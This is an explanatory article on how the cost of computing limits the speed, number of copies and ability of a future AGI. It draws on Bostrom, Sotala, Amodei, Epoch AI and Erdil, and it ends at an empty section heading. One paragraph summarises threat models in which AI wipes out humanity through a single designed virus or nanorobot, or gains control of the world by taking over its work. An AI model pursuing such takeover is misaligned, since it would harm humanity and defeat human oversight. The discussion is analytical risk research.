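# Superhuman speed, scale and capability as reasons AGI could be transformative, and how far each depends on cost

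## What is the argument, and where does cost enter it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as a skilled person. Many of those who study or build AI expect AGI to be transformative, meaning it would cause change on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution, and some expect it to endanger humanity. Much of the case for either expectation rests on three human limits that software does not by nature share. People think at a roughly fixed speed, they cannot be copied, and even the most capable can do only so much. But software runs on computers, and computer time costs money, so the number of copies that can run, the speed at which they work and the effort they can put into a hard problem all depend partly on cost.

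### The argument as premises and conclusion

1. Science, government and much of the economy depend on intellectual work. Three things limit how much of it people can do: the speed of human thought, the number of skilled people, and the range of human ability.
2. None of these limits binds an AI. Its owners can run it on faster hardware, start more copies of it, and improve it beyond the level of the ablest person.
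3. So an AI that merely equals a skilled person when it first appears could soon do far more than people can.
4. An increase of that size in intellectual work would be transformative.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the first premise in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to that year's Edge question, "What will change everything?" He argued that human brain power is probably the main factor in how fast civilization develops.

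Cost enters at step 3, with the word "soon". Every additional copy needs hardware that somebody must be willing to pay for. The usual answer is that the copies would earn enough to cover this cost. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that the trends of the early 2020s might have led one to expect the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour. Their owners could then put them to work at a large profit, use it to rent more chips, run more copies, and repeat. A system that costs more than the person it replaces brings in no such profit unless buyers will pay above the human rate for speed or for an ability that no person has.

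Step 4 also requires that more intellectual work lead to more results instead of waiting for slow experiments. This condition would matter even if computing were free.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named each of the three differences. *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present-day thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, whether or not it is faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares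 this to the gap between people and other animals.

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, explains why ten copies of a system are not equivalent to one copy running ten times as fast, although both get through the same amount of thinking in an hour. Extra copies help only when a task can be divided, and they then have to spend effort exchanging information. Each part of the task still takes as long as before. Someone who worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast system therefore seems able to do whatever a comparable group can do, and at least as well. The guide considers one exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but argues that a single fast system could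 try different approaches one after another.

Bostrom thinks the three forms suit different tasks but that each could eventually build the other two. In his terms, they differ in "direct reach" but share "indirect reach".

### Why the hardware ratio is not a ratio of thinking speeds

Bostrom supported the case for machine speed by comparing the components of brains and computers. In a passage from his book, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 Hz, or 200 signals a second, and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz, or two billion steps a second, which is ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second at most, while electronic processors can communicate at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times as fast.

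The ratio compares single components, so we can't conclude from it that a digital mind will think ten million times as fast as a person. The brain makes up for slow components by using nearly a hundred billion of them at once. Bostrom himself notes that whatever the brain does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence, so the rest has to happen in parallel.

As a crude calculation, suppose that 100 billion neurons each fire 200 times a second, and that a computer needs one processor step to stand in for each firing. Keeping up with the brain would then take 20 trillion steps a second. A 2 GHz processor that takes one step at a time manages two billion, so thinking at human speed would take ten thousand of them. The calculation shows how a processor can run ten million times faster than a neuron and still be slower than a whole brain, because the brain has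 so many neurons. It is not a serious estimate of what a brain computes, since neurons do not all fire at their peak rate and each firing affects many other cells. In 2014 Bostrom judged that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers, and that only the largest supercomputers were reaching the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

The speed of a digital mind thus depends on how much hardware its owner gives it, and also on how well the work divides among the parts. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, approached the second of these through Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors speed the program up by a factor of

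1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

With *f* = 0.9 and a thousand processors, the program runs a little under 10 times as fast. Adding processors can never make it more than 10 times as fast, because the tenth of the program that must run in sequence takes as long as before. Several orders of magnitude more computing power might therefore produce only a modest gain in speed. Sotala suggests the extra hardware could instead let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations before a decision, which would improve its thinking without making it much faster.

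### Sotala's list of advantages

Sotala's paper covers more ground than Bostrom's three forms. His "digital minds" include both AGI and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds that someone has transferred to a computer, and he sorts their possible advantages into four groups:

- **Hardware.** A digital mind can gain speed, parallel processing power and memory. Small differences add up: a mind that works 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month over a year.
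- **Self-improvement.** It could rewrite its own algorithms, add modules for special purposes such as reading program code, and remove boredom or fatigue.
- **Co-operation.** Copies could share one set of goals, misunderstand each other less often than people do, and pass on a skill as soon as one of them has learned it.
- **Freedom from human handicaps.** It might avoid the biases and self-serving reasoning that lead people astray.

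Sotala says that the hardware advantages need hardware to keep improving, and that copying needs enough machines to run the copies. Nearly everything else on his list depends on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, which was an open question when he wrote.

Copying has the clearest economics. A human worker takes two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child in the United States to the age of 18. Making another digital worker costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it, but that access is a continuing expense. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, argues that a new copy is worth making as long as it earns more than its upkeep, so owners may keep making copies until the wage a copy can earn falls to the cost of its hardware. The price of computing therefore determines whether copying is worthwhile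 and how far it goes.

In 2012 nobody could say how much that upkeep would be. Sotala collected estimates of the processing power needed for a single mind, which ranged from about 10¹¹ operations a second for an AGI free to use any method that works to 10²⁵ for a detailed emulation of a human brain. Because the estimates spanned fourteen orders of magnitude, writers could say that cost would limit the number of copies, but not whether the limit would be a handful or billions.

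### Amodei's country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, bases a version of the argument on large language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants. He dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. The system he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. The computing resources used to train it can run millions of instances, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or together on one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

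He bases his figure for speed on observations of language models, not on neurons and microprocessors. The models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He adds that larger models tend to be slower and better chips tend to make them faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out up to 2024.

The four-step argument starts with an AI that equals a skilled person, while Amodei starts with a system that has all three advantages on its first day. He also explains where the hardware comes from, since a company that has just trained a model already has the chips. The copies can therefore run, but running them may not be worthwhile, because a chip running a copy still uses electricity and isn't available to train the next model.

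Amodei repeated the description almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), then turned to the dangers. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in one country, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. In the same passage he mentioned AI systems operating hundreds of times faster than people, so the tenfold figure is best read as part of a thought experiment, not a forecast.

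### What it means to pay for AI work

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. A model typically writes one token at a time, and each token requires computation.

Developers pay for computation during training, when they adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well, and during inference, when they run the trained model to do work. Duplicating the file that contains a trained model costs almost nothing; the expense comes from running it. In discussions of AGI, a "copy" therefore means one running instance of the model, working on its own task alongside others. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy produces, and throughput is the number that all the copies on a set of chips produce together. A set of chips can have high throughput even if each copy works slowly.

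Developers pay for training once and for inference at every use. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model costs $1 billion and inference costs $2 for each hour's worth of human work. If the model does a billion hours of work over its lifetime, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour, but that falls to 10 cents if it does ten billion. Inference still costs $2 an hour however much the model is used.

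This difference affects what it costs to make an AI more able. The cost of a larger training run becomes small per task once enough people use the model, like the cost of writing a computer program. Inference scaling gets better answers from the same model by using more computation on each task, so the user pays for the improvement every time.

To compare an AI with a worker, we need the AI's hourly cost, which is the cost of having it do the work that a skilled person does in one hour. If a copy costs $30 for each hour it runs and completes ten hours of human work in that time, its hourly cost is $3. The cost ratio is the AI's cost for a task divided by the human cost of the same task, so the AI is cheaper when the ratio is below 1.

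One relation connects these costs with the number of copies:

**copies = computing budget / computing needed per copy**

Imagine a company with 100,000 chips, each costing $3 an hour to run. One copy of its model uses one chip (in practice, several copies can often share one) and works as fast as a skilled person who costs $60 an hour. The company can run 100,000 copies at $3 an hour each, a cost ratio of 0.05. Now suppose the model needs 100 times as much computing per copy to reach the same level of ability.

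| | One chip per copy | 100 chips per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hourly cost | $3 | $300 |
| Cost ratio | 0.05 | 5 |

The model has the same ability in both columns, but it could replace a large workforce at a profit in the first and loses money on ordinary work in the second. Forethought makes the same point about real systems. If developers reach a given ability by using 100 times as much inference, instead of by more training, they can run the new model on only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise says that spending more on inference could mean fewer copies running at once and a more expensive first human-level AI.

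Speed and ability also draw on this budget. An owner who wants each copy to work faster, or to put more computation into each problem, will usually have to run fewer copies. Anyone who describes an AGI with millions of copies, hundredfold speed and superhuman ability is assuming that one budget can cover all three at once.

### Definitions of AGI with and without a cost condition

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because only some definitions include a price.

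Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI by ability alone, as a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level and can learn efficiently. A system that met this definition would count as AGI even if an hour of its work cost a million dollars. But the chapter adds low cost when it illustrates the idea, describing a tireless expert who works for less than the minimum wage. It also mentions a reported contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that instead defined AGI by the money it brings in, $100 billion for OpenAI.

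Other writers make cost an explicit requirement. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest whose definition of AGI required AI to be able to perform nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), uses "transformative AGI" for a system that meets this definition and sets the cost limit at $25 an hour. That sum has to cover inference, a share of the cost of training, and a robot body where the task needs one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a figure above the 90th percentile of human labour income because they did not want their case to depend on a technicality about price.

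Even with that allowance, the condition excludes a great deal. In one example, AGIs as intelligent as people advise heads of government and write well-cited scientific papers, but need outsized computing resources to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would find this amazing but would not count it as transformative AGI.

The condition also has a large effect on their forecast, which multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary events and arrives at 0.4%. An hourly inference cost below $25 is the least likely of the ten, at 16%. Without that factor, and with the others unchanged, the product would be about 2.5%, or six times as high. The 16% is open to dispute because it relies on a comparison between computer hardware and the human brain, not on what people pay to run models.

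Such definitions can lead people to disagree about when AGI arrived even when they agree about what happened. Suppose that in 2030 a company builds a system that can do any expert's desk work for $1,000 an hour, and that the price then halves every year. By 2034 it has fallen to about $63, close to what many experts cost. A forecaster who defines AGI by ability will say that it arrived in 2030, and one who requires human cost or less will say 2034 or later. If both use "AGI" to refer to ability and "transformative" to refer to effects, they can agree on 2030 and discuss where they do disagree, which is how much effect such a system would have while it was still expensive.

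The notion of "human level" is also difficult because, as Keep the Future Human points out, people differ enormously in ability, and an AI may be far ahead of them in one skill and behind in another. Forethought suggests the more manageable question of whether the first systems that do a particular job better than people will cost more or less than the wages for that job. The answer can differ between jobs, so a single model might cost less than a human programmer but more than a human bookkeeper.

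How much cost matters also depends on the danger or benefit in question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the scenarios in which AGI threatens human survival into two kinds. In some, a superintelligent system performs one exceptional feat, such as designing a virus or a nanorobot that could wipe out humanity. It would need to do so only once, and they consider the cost irrelevant. In others, AI takes over an enormous number of tasks that people already do, and so gains control of the world. That can happen only if the machines are cheap enough to use everywhere.

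## How many copies could run at once?

AI can take over a large share of the world's work only if a great many copies run at the same time. The first copies can run on the chips that trained the model. There are thousands of these chips, because training requires processing trillions of tokens within a few months.

### From training a model to running it

Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of the number of copies. A language model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. To read or write one token, chips multiply each parameter by some value and add the result to a total, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token. During training, the chips also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter for each token. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

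If training lasts *T* seconds, the chips carry out 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. A copy that writes *s* tokens a second needs 2*Ns* operations a second. Dividing what the chips can do by what one copy needs gives

**copies = 3D / (T × s)**

The number of copies that could run at once on the chips used for training doesn't depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much computing to run, but it also takes ten times as many chips to train on the same text in the same time.

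Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens (*D* = 10¹³) in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and then uses the same chips to run copies at 10 tokens a second, roughly the pace of human thought. The formula gives about 350,000 copies. During training, the chips processed about 1.16 million tokens a second. Writing a token takes a third of the computing that training on one does, so the chips can write about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for 350,000 copies.

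A copy that writes at the speed of human thought does one person's work only if it can finish a task in about as many tokens as a person would need. Suppose it needs 100 times as many, because it reasons at great length or makes many attempts before one succeeds. The chips can still run 350,000 copies, but together these do the work of only about 3,500 people, a number that a company could hire.

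These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the inputs. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the model in the example had ten times the parameters and were trained on ten times the text, training it in the same 100 days would take 100 times as many chips, which could then run 3.5 million copies. Amodei expects the clusters of about 2027 to be able to run his "country of geniuses", which would need far more chips than the original example has. Even at the low end of his description, a million copies working at ten times human speed would have to generate 100 million tokens a second, about 30 times what the original example's chips can produce.

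Other estimates are far higher. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagined a human-level AI arriving around 2036. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses the brain as a guide to how much computing such an AI would need. On those figures, the computing that trained the AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which he put at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The same calculation gives about 95,000 copies for a year in the example above. Karnofsky's total is thousands of times higher because he assumed that training would take far more computing, relative to running the model, than it does in the example. He treated his total as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Cotra and Piper wrote in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*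 that a lab whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000, which would give a lab of 1,000 people the equivalent of 100 million workers.

Forecasts of the first AGI population that use this kind of division range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human-equivalent workers. Much of this range comes from different assumptions about the cost per token. If each new model costs much more to run than the last, the population grows slowly because most of the additional chips go into running a larger model. The population grows as fast as the supply of chips if better algorithms keep the cost per token steady.

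### Why inference gets less out of the same chips

The formula assumes that chips do as many useful operations per second in inference as in training. In practice they do fewer, because a model can process long stretches of text at once in training but writes its answers one token at a time in inference. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and their arithmetic units often sit idle during the fetch.

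*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, works through the example of Kimi K2.6, a model that has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them to produce each token. On a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, fetching the parameters takes nearly a thousandth of a second. Operators share each fetch among hundreds of users by generating text for them all at once. They can also have a small, fast model guess the next few tokens and have the large model check the guesses together, which raises throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

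Long contexts are a harder problem. A model's context is the text it works from as it writes: the user's request, any documents it has opened, and its own work so far. The chips store intermediate results for every token of context and must also fetch these results each time the model writes a new token. Each user's results are separate, so serving many users at once does not reduce the amount fetched for each one. The model also has to read the whole context before it starts to answer, which takes additional computation.

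Epoch AI estimated how much input length affects the output of all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips with some 40% of the world's AI computing power. Running a model like Kimi K2.6, these chips could together generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million a second, one-fortieth as many. An AGI that works on long projects would often need long inputs. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software over many steps, already average about 25,000 tokens of input per request, and their sessions can grow to several hundred thousand tokens.

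However, the formula undercounts chips because it includes only those used in the training run. A large developer has many others for experiments and for serving customers. A better estimate would start from the number of chips a real company uses for inference.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated how many "human-equivalent digital workers" OpenAI could put to work on the tasks that GPT-5, its leading model at the time, could do.

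They began with the number of tokens that GPT-5 writes in a day, which they estimated in two ways:

- **From chips.** Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, one of which is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. It put OpenAI's inference fleet at about 480,000 of these. If inference uses between 5% and 30% of the chips' rated power, the fleet performs about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.
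- **From usage.** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, and with a quarter as many tokens again for other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining these gave a median of 19 trillion. They then tried two methods of estimating how many tokens make up a person's working day, which gave very different answers.

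One method treats human thought as a stream of words. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought.

The other method is based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs to finish a job. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks it has also timed people doing, has software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on each, which is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by the daily figures gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as the person would have "thought".

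Denain and colleagues combined the two methods rather than rely entirely on either, because the ratio of human to machine tokens depends on the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Their combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the median is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The estimate also covers only what GPT-5 could do. Seven million digital workers could not have taken over the jobs of seven million people, because nearly every job includes tasks that the model would have failed at however many tokens it used. Failed attempts at tasks within its range also use tokens, so if half of all attempts fail, each useful result takes about twice as many tokens as a single attempt.

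A digital worker in this sense is an amount of output rather than a running copy. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, enough for about 6 million copies to run at once at 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. The copies run day and night, so each works three times as many hours as a person, but it may take several hours to do what a person does in one.

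Seven million digital workers would outnumber the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million. Epoch AI concludes that 7 million workers could not produce explosive economic growth even if they could do everything people do. AI research is a much smaller field, in which the leading companies employed roughly 10,000 people in total, many of whom were not researchers. If AI could do research well enough to replace human researchers, a few million digital workers would enlarge the field enormously.

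### Estimates based on the brain

An older method counts digital workers without using tokens. It divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, assuming that an AGI will need about as much. Epoch AI applies this method to OpenAI for comparison, using a common estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. The inference fleet's 10²⁵ operations a day come to about 1.16 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for about 116,000 brains.

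The article describes this result as around 500 times smaller than its own, but seven million is only about 60 times 116,000. If the comparison counts only the eight hours a day that a person works, the same computing power is enough for about 350,000 brains, and the ratio falls to 20. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, and the article's summary refers to "tens of millions" of workers, so the comparison may date from an earlier version of the calculation.

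| How to count one worker | Workers on OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day (speed of thought) | about 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day (METR's tasks) | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Both combined | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (brain), day and night | about 116,000 |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (brain), eight hours a day | about 350,000 |

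Even the corrected gap of 20 means that, by the token method, GPT-5 did a day of human work with a twentieth of the computing that the brain supposedly performs in a working day. Software may need less computing than the brain for the same work. It is also possible that the gap reflects what GPT-5 couldn't do, since it had only some of the brain's abilities and the rest may take much more computing. If they do, the brain-based figure could be more accurate for a true AGI.

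The brain-based figure is also less certain than the token-based one. On the lowest estimate Sotala collected, OpenAI's chips could have run a billion minds, and on the highest, less than one. The token method at least starts from the measured behaviour of a working system.

### How far the 2026 figures move the estimate

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, split about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. That leaves about 870,000 for inference, 1.8 times the October 2025 estimate. Much of the difference comes from growth over the intervening months, because OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power every year.

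The new estimate has a firmer basis than the old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales of each chip model and the power each one draws to estimate a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on computing gave 1.64 million.

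If nothing else had changed, 1.8 times the chips would have meant about 13 million digital workers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI's computing power will grow about fourfold again during 2026, which would bring the number to around 50 million by the end of the year. That extrapolation holds the model and its token use fixed at their 2025 values. Newer models can do more of the work that people do, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power they need per token.

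Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of them. If all of those chips had run GPT-5 at the rate used in the 7 million estimate, they would have supported about 230 million workers, well under a tenth of the world's workforce.

Reported token volumes have also risen, but they are a poor guide to the number of workers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives 6 billion tokens a minute for OpenAI's service to software developers in October 2025, or about 8.6 trillion a day. Panto, a software vendor and a weaker source, gives 15 billion a minute for 2026, or 21.6 trillion a day, which is more than the 19 trillion that Denain and colleagues estimated for the whole company. The rise from 8.6 trillion to 21.6 trillion does not show that the digital workforce has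 more than doubled.

Such totals probably include the tokens that models read as well as write, and models read far more than they write. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. Epoch AI calculates that if Google's models read eight tokens for every one they write, about 130 million of those are output. At the same ratio, OpenAI's 21.6 trillion tokens a day would include 2.4 trillion tokens of output.

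Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips can generate avoids this difficulty, because it counts only output. Dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks gives a rough count of workers. The estimate is based on Kimi K2.6 rather than GPT-5, but Epoch AI rates the two models as about equally capable.

| Input per request | Output of all Blackwell chips | Workers, at 1 million tokens per human hour | Workers, at 100,000 tokens per human hour |
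|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | 220 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second | 5 million | 54 million |

The highest number is 400 times the lowest, even though the chips and the model are the same throughout. Context length accounts for a factor of 40, and tokens per task for a factor of 10. Both factors are much larger than the 1.8-fold growth in OpenAI's fleet.

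A personal blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, estimates that the whole world's chips could run only 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, almost the same number that Denain and colleagues gave for OpenAI alone. It assumes that each digital employee produces 100 tokens a second, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day, which is well within the range from METR's tasks. The total is low mostly because of the post's figure for throughput, in which 3.6 million chips together produce about 680 million tokens a second. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for the longest contexts and about a thirtieth of its figure for the shortest. The total also counts only employees working at the same moment, and the same chips could cover three eight-hour shifts a day.

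The copies would also have to compete with other users for chips. Epoch AI estimates that if the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens of output a second. With the longest contexts, helping human programmers could therefore take up all the tokens that the world's Blackwell chips can produce.

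### Chips, efficiency and tokens per task

All of these estimates are versions of one calculation:

**workers = chips × tokens per chip per day / tokens per human working day**

The number of chips is the best known of the three. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. A company can outgrow the industry only until it has most of the industry's chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and keep quadrupling while the world triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

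The number of tokens a chip can generate depends on the model's design, the context length, how fully the operator can use the hardware and how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. If model size and context length stay fixed, Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to generate tokens to grow about 3.4-fold a year through more and better chips. Algorithms that achieve the same ability with a smaller model would add to this growth.

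The number of tokens per task is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how the first AGI reaches human level. A model that does most work easily might need no more tokens than GPT-5 used on METR's tasks. One that reaches human level only by reasoning at great length would need many more, and Forethought expects this to make the first AGI less disruptive than people have assumed. If it needed 100 times as many, that would cancel out more than three years of growth in chips at fourfold a year.

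## How fast can an AI work, and what does extra speed cost?

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones, but the fast copies produce fewer tokens in total, so each token costs more. A given model also has a maximum speed on a given kind of chip, no matter how much its owner is willing to pay.

### Why fast tokens cost more

A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so the time the chips take to read its parameters from memory limits its speed.

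Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, just fits on a single H100 if each weight takes one byte. The chip reads about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read all the weights, which it must do for each token. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 47 tokens a second, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

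Operators fill the idle time by letting a batch of users share each reading of the weights. If there are *b* users, the model has *N* weights that occupy *W* bytes, the memory delivers *B* bytes a second and the chip performs *C* operations a second, then

**time per token = the larger of W/B and 2Nb/C**

With fewer than about 300 users, reading takes longer than arithmetic, so every user still gets 47 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $11.80 with one user and 4 cents with 300. Beyond 300, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and additional users slow everyone down without making the tokens any cheaper. (In practice the limit comes sooner, because each user's context also takes up memory.)

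To generate more than 47 tokens a second, the operator has to split the weights across several chips, so that each chip reads only some of them. The chips must then combine their results before the model can continue. A language model's layers run one after another, and in a standard design the chips exchange results about four times per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token requires about 320 exchanges. Each exchange takes a minimum time however little data it carries, and exchanges among more chips take longer. Eventually, adding another chip increases the exchange time by more than it reduces the reading time.

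### Erdil's model of speed and cost

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated where that point lies. In a simple version of his model, the time a model needs when it runs on *n* chips is

**time per token = R/n + 2E(√n − 1)**

*R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. *E* is the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the delay of one hop between two chips. The total delay from exchanges grows with the square root of *n*, the number of chips, because with the best division of the weights each exchange involves only about √*n* chips. The model runs fastest on (*R*/*E*)^(2/3) chips.

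For Llama 3 70B with two bytes per weight, *R* is about 42 milliseconds. With 320 exchanges and a hop of one microsecond, *E* is 0.32 milliseconds. The formula then gives these speeds:

| Chips | Reading, milliseconds | Exchanges, milliseconds | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

Going from 2 chips to 26 makes the model five times as fast. With 100 chips it is slower than with 26.

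This version of the formula understates the cost of speed because it ignores how much data the chips can send each other per second. It puts the cost per token at the fastest setting at only about three times that of the arithmetic alone. Every user in a batch adds data to every exchange, so a fast service has to keep its batches small, which leaves fewer users to share the cost of the chips. Erdil's full model includes this limit and more realistic delays, of at least 6.8 microseconds per exchange on H100s. It also assumes that a small model guesses tokens ahead for the large one to check.

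At $2 an hour for each H100, the full model gives the following results:

| Model | Speed providers would choose, tokens a second | Cost per million tokens at that speed | Maximum speed, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 106 |

The maximum speed is at most about twice what providers would choose, but it costs far more. For GPT-4, whose design Erdil took from an unofficial report, the maximum requires 460 chips working for one user. That costs $920 an hour, or about $2,400 per million tokens. This is more than 500 times the price in the table, for 74% more speed. An operator could greatly reduce the cost by letting a few more users share the chips at a slightly lower speed.

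To work out which speed providers would choose, Erdil assumed that a token's value to the buyer rises as a power of its speed. He found that a power of about 3 fitted the speeds on offer in 2024, though the caption to the results above gives 4. With a power of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. He inferred the power from the speeds providers offered rather than from data on buyers, so it would be wrong if providers had other reasons for choosing those speeds.

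Erdil's model also implies that, as a rule of thumb, the speed of an AI that uses all its weights for every token falls with the square root of its size, so one with four times as many weights runs about half as fast. Measurements that Pope and colleagues published in 2022 fit this rule well. On Google's chips, versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest version's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

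A model's speed rises only with the cube root of the rate at which chips can read memory, so doubling that rate makes the model about 26% faster. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by around 25% at a given cost per token and halved the number of chips needed to serve a model. Hardware progress has therefore increased the number of copies more than the speed of each one. On these figures, it would take about three generations of chips to offset the slowdown from a fourfold increase in model size.

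Delays between chips are the main reason for this slow progress. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, explains that without these delays an operator could quadruple a model's speed each time it doubled its spending per token, with no upper limit.

Software can also raise speed. A small model can guess tokens ahead for a large one without changing the quality of the text. Erdil calculated that this would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and increase the cost per token by 12%, assuming that the large model accepts 80% of the guesses.

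Long contexts make even slow service expensive, because a larger batch doesn't reduce the data that must be read from memory for each user's context. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, a context of 100,000 tokens adds 36 billion bytes of reading per user for every token generated. At $2 an hour per H100, this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens. An AI that works on long projects may therefore be expensive to run even at low speed.

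### The same thousand chips, run fast or slow

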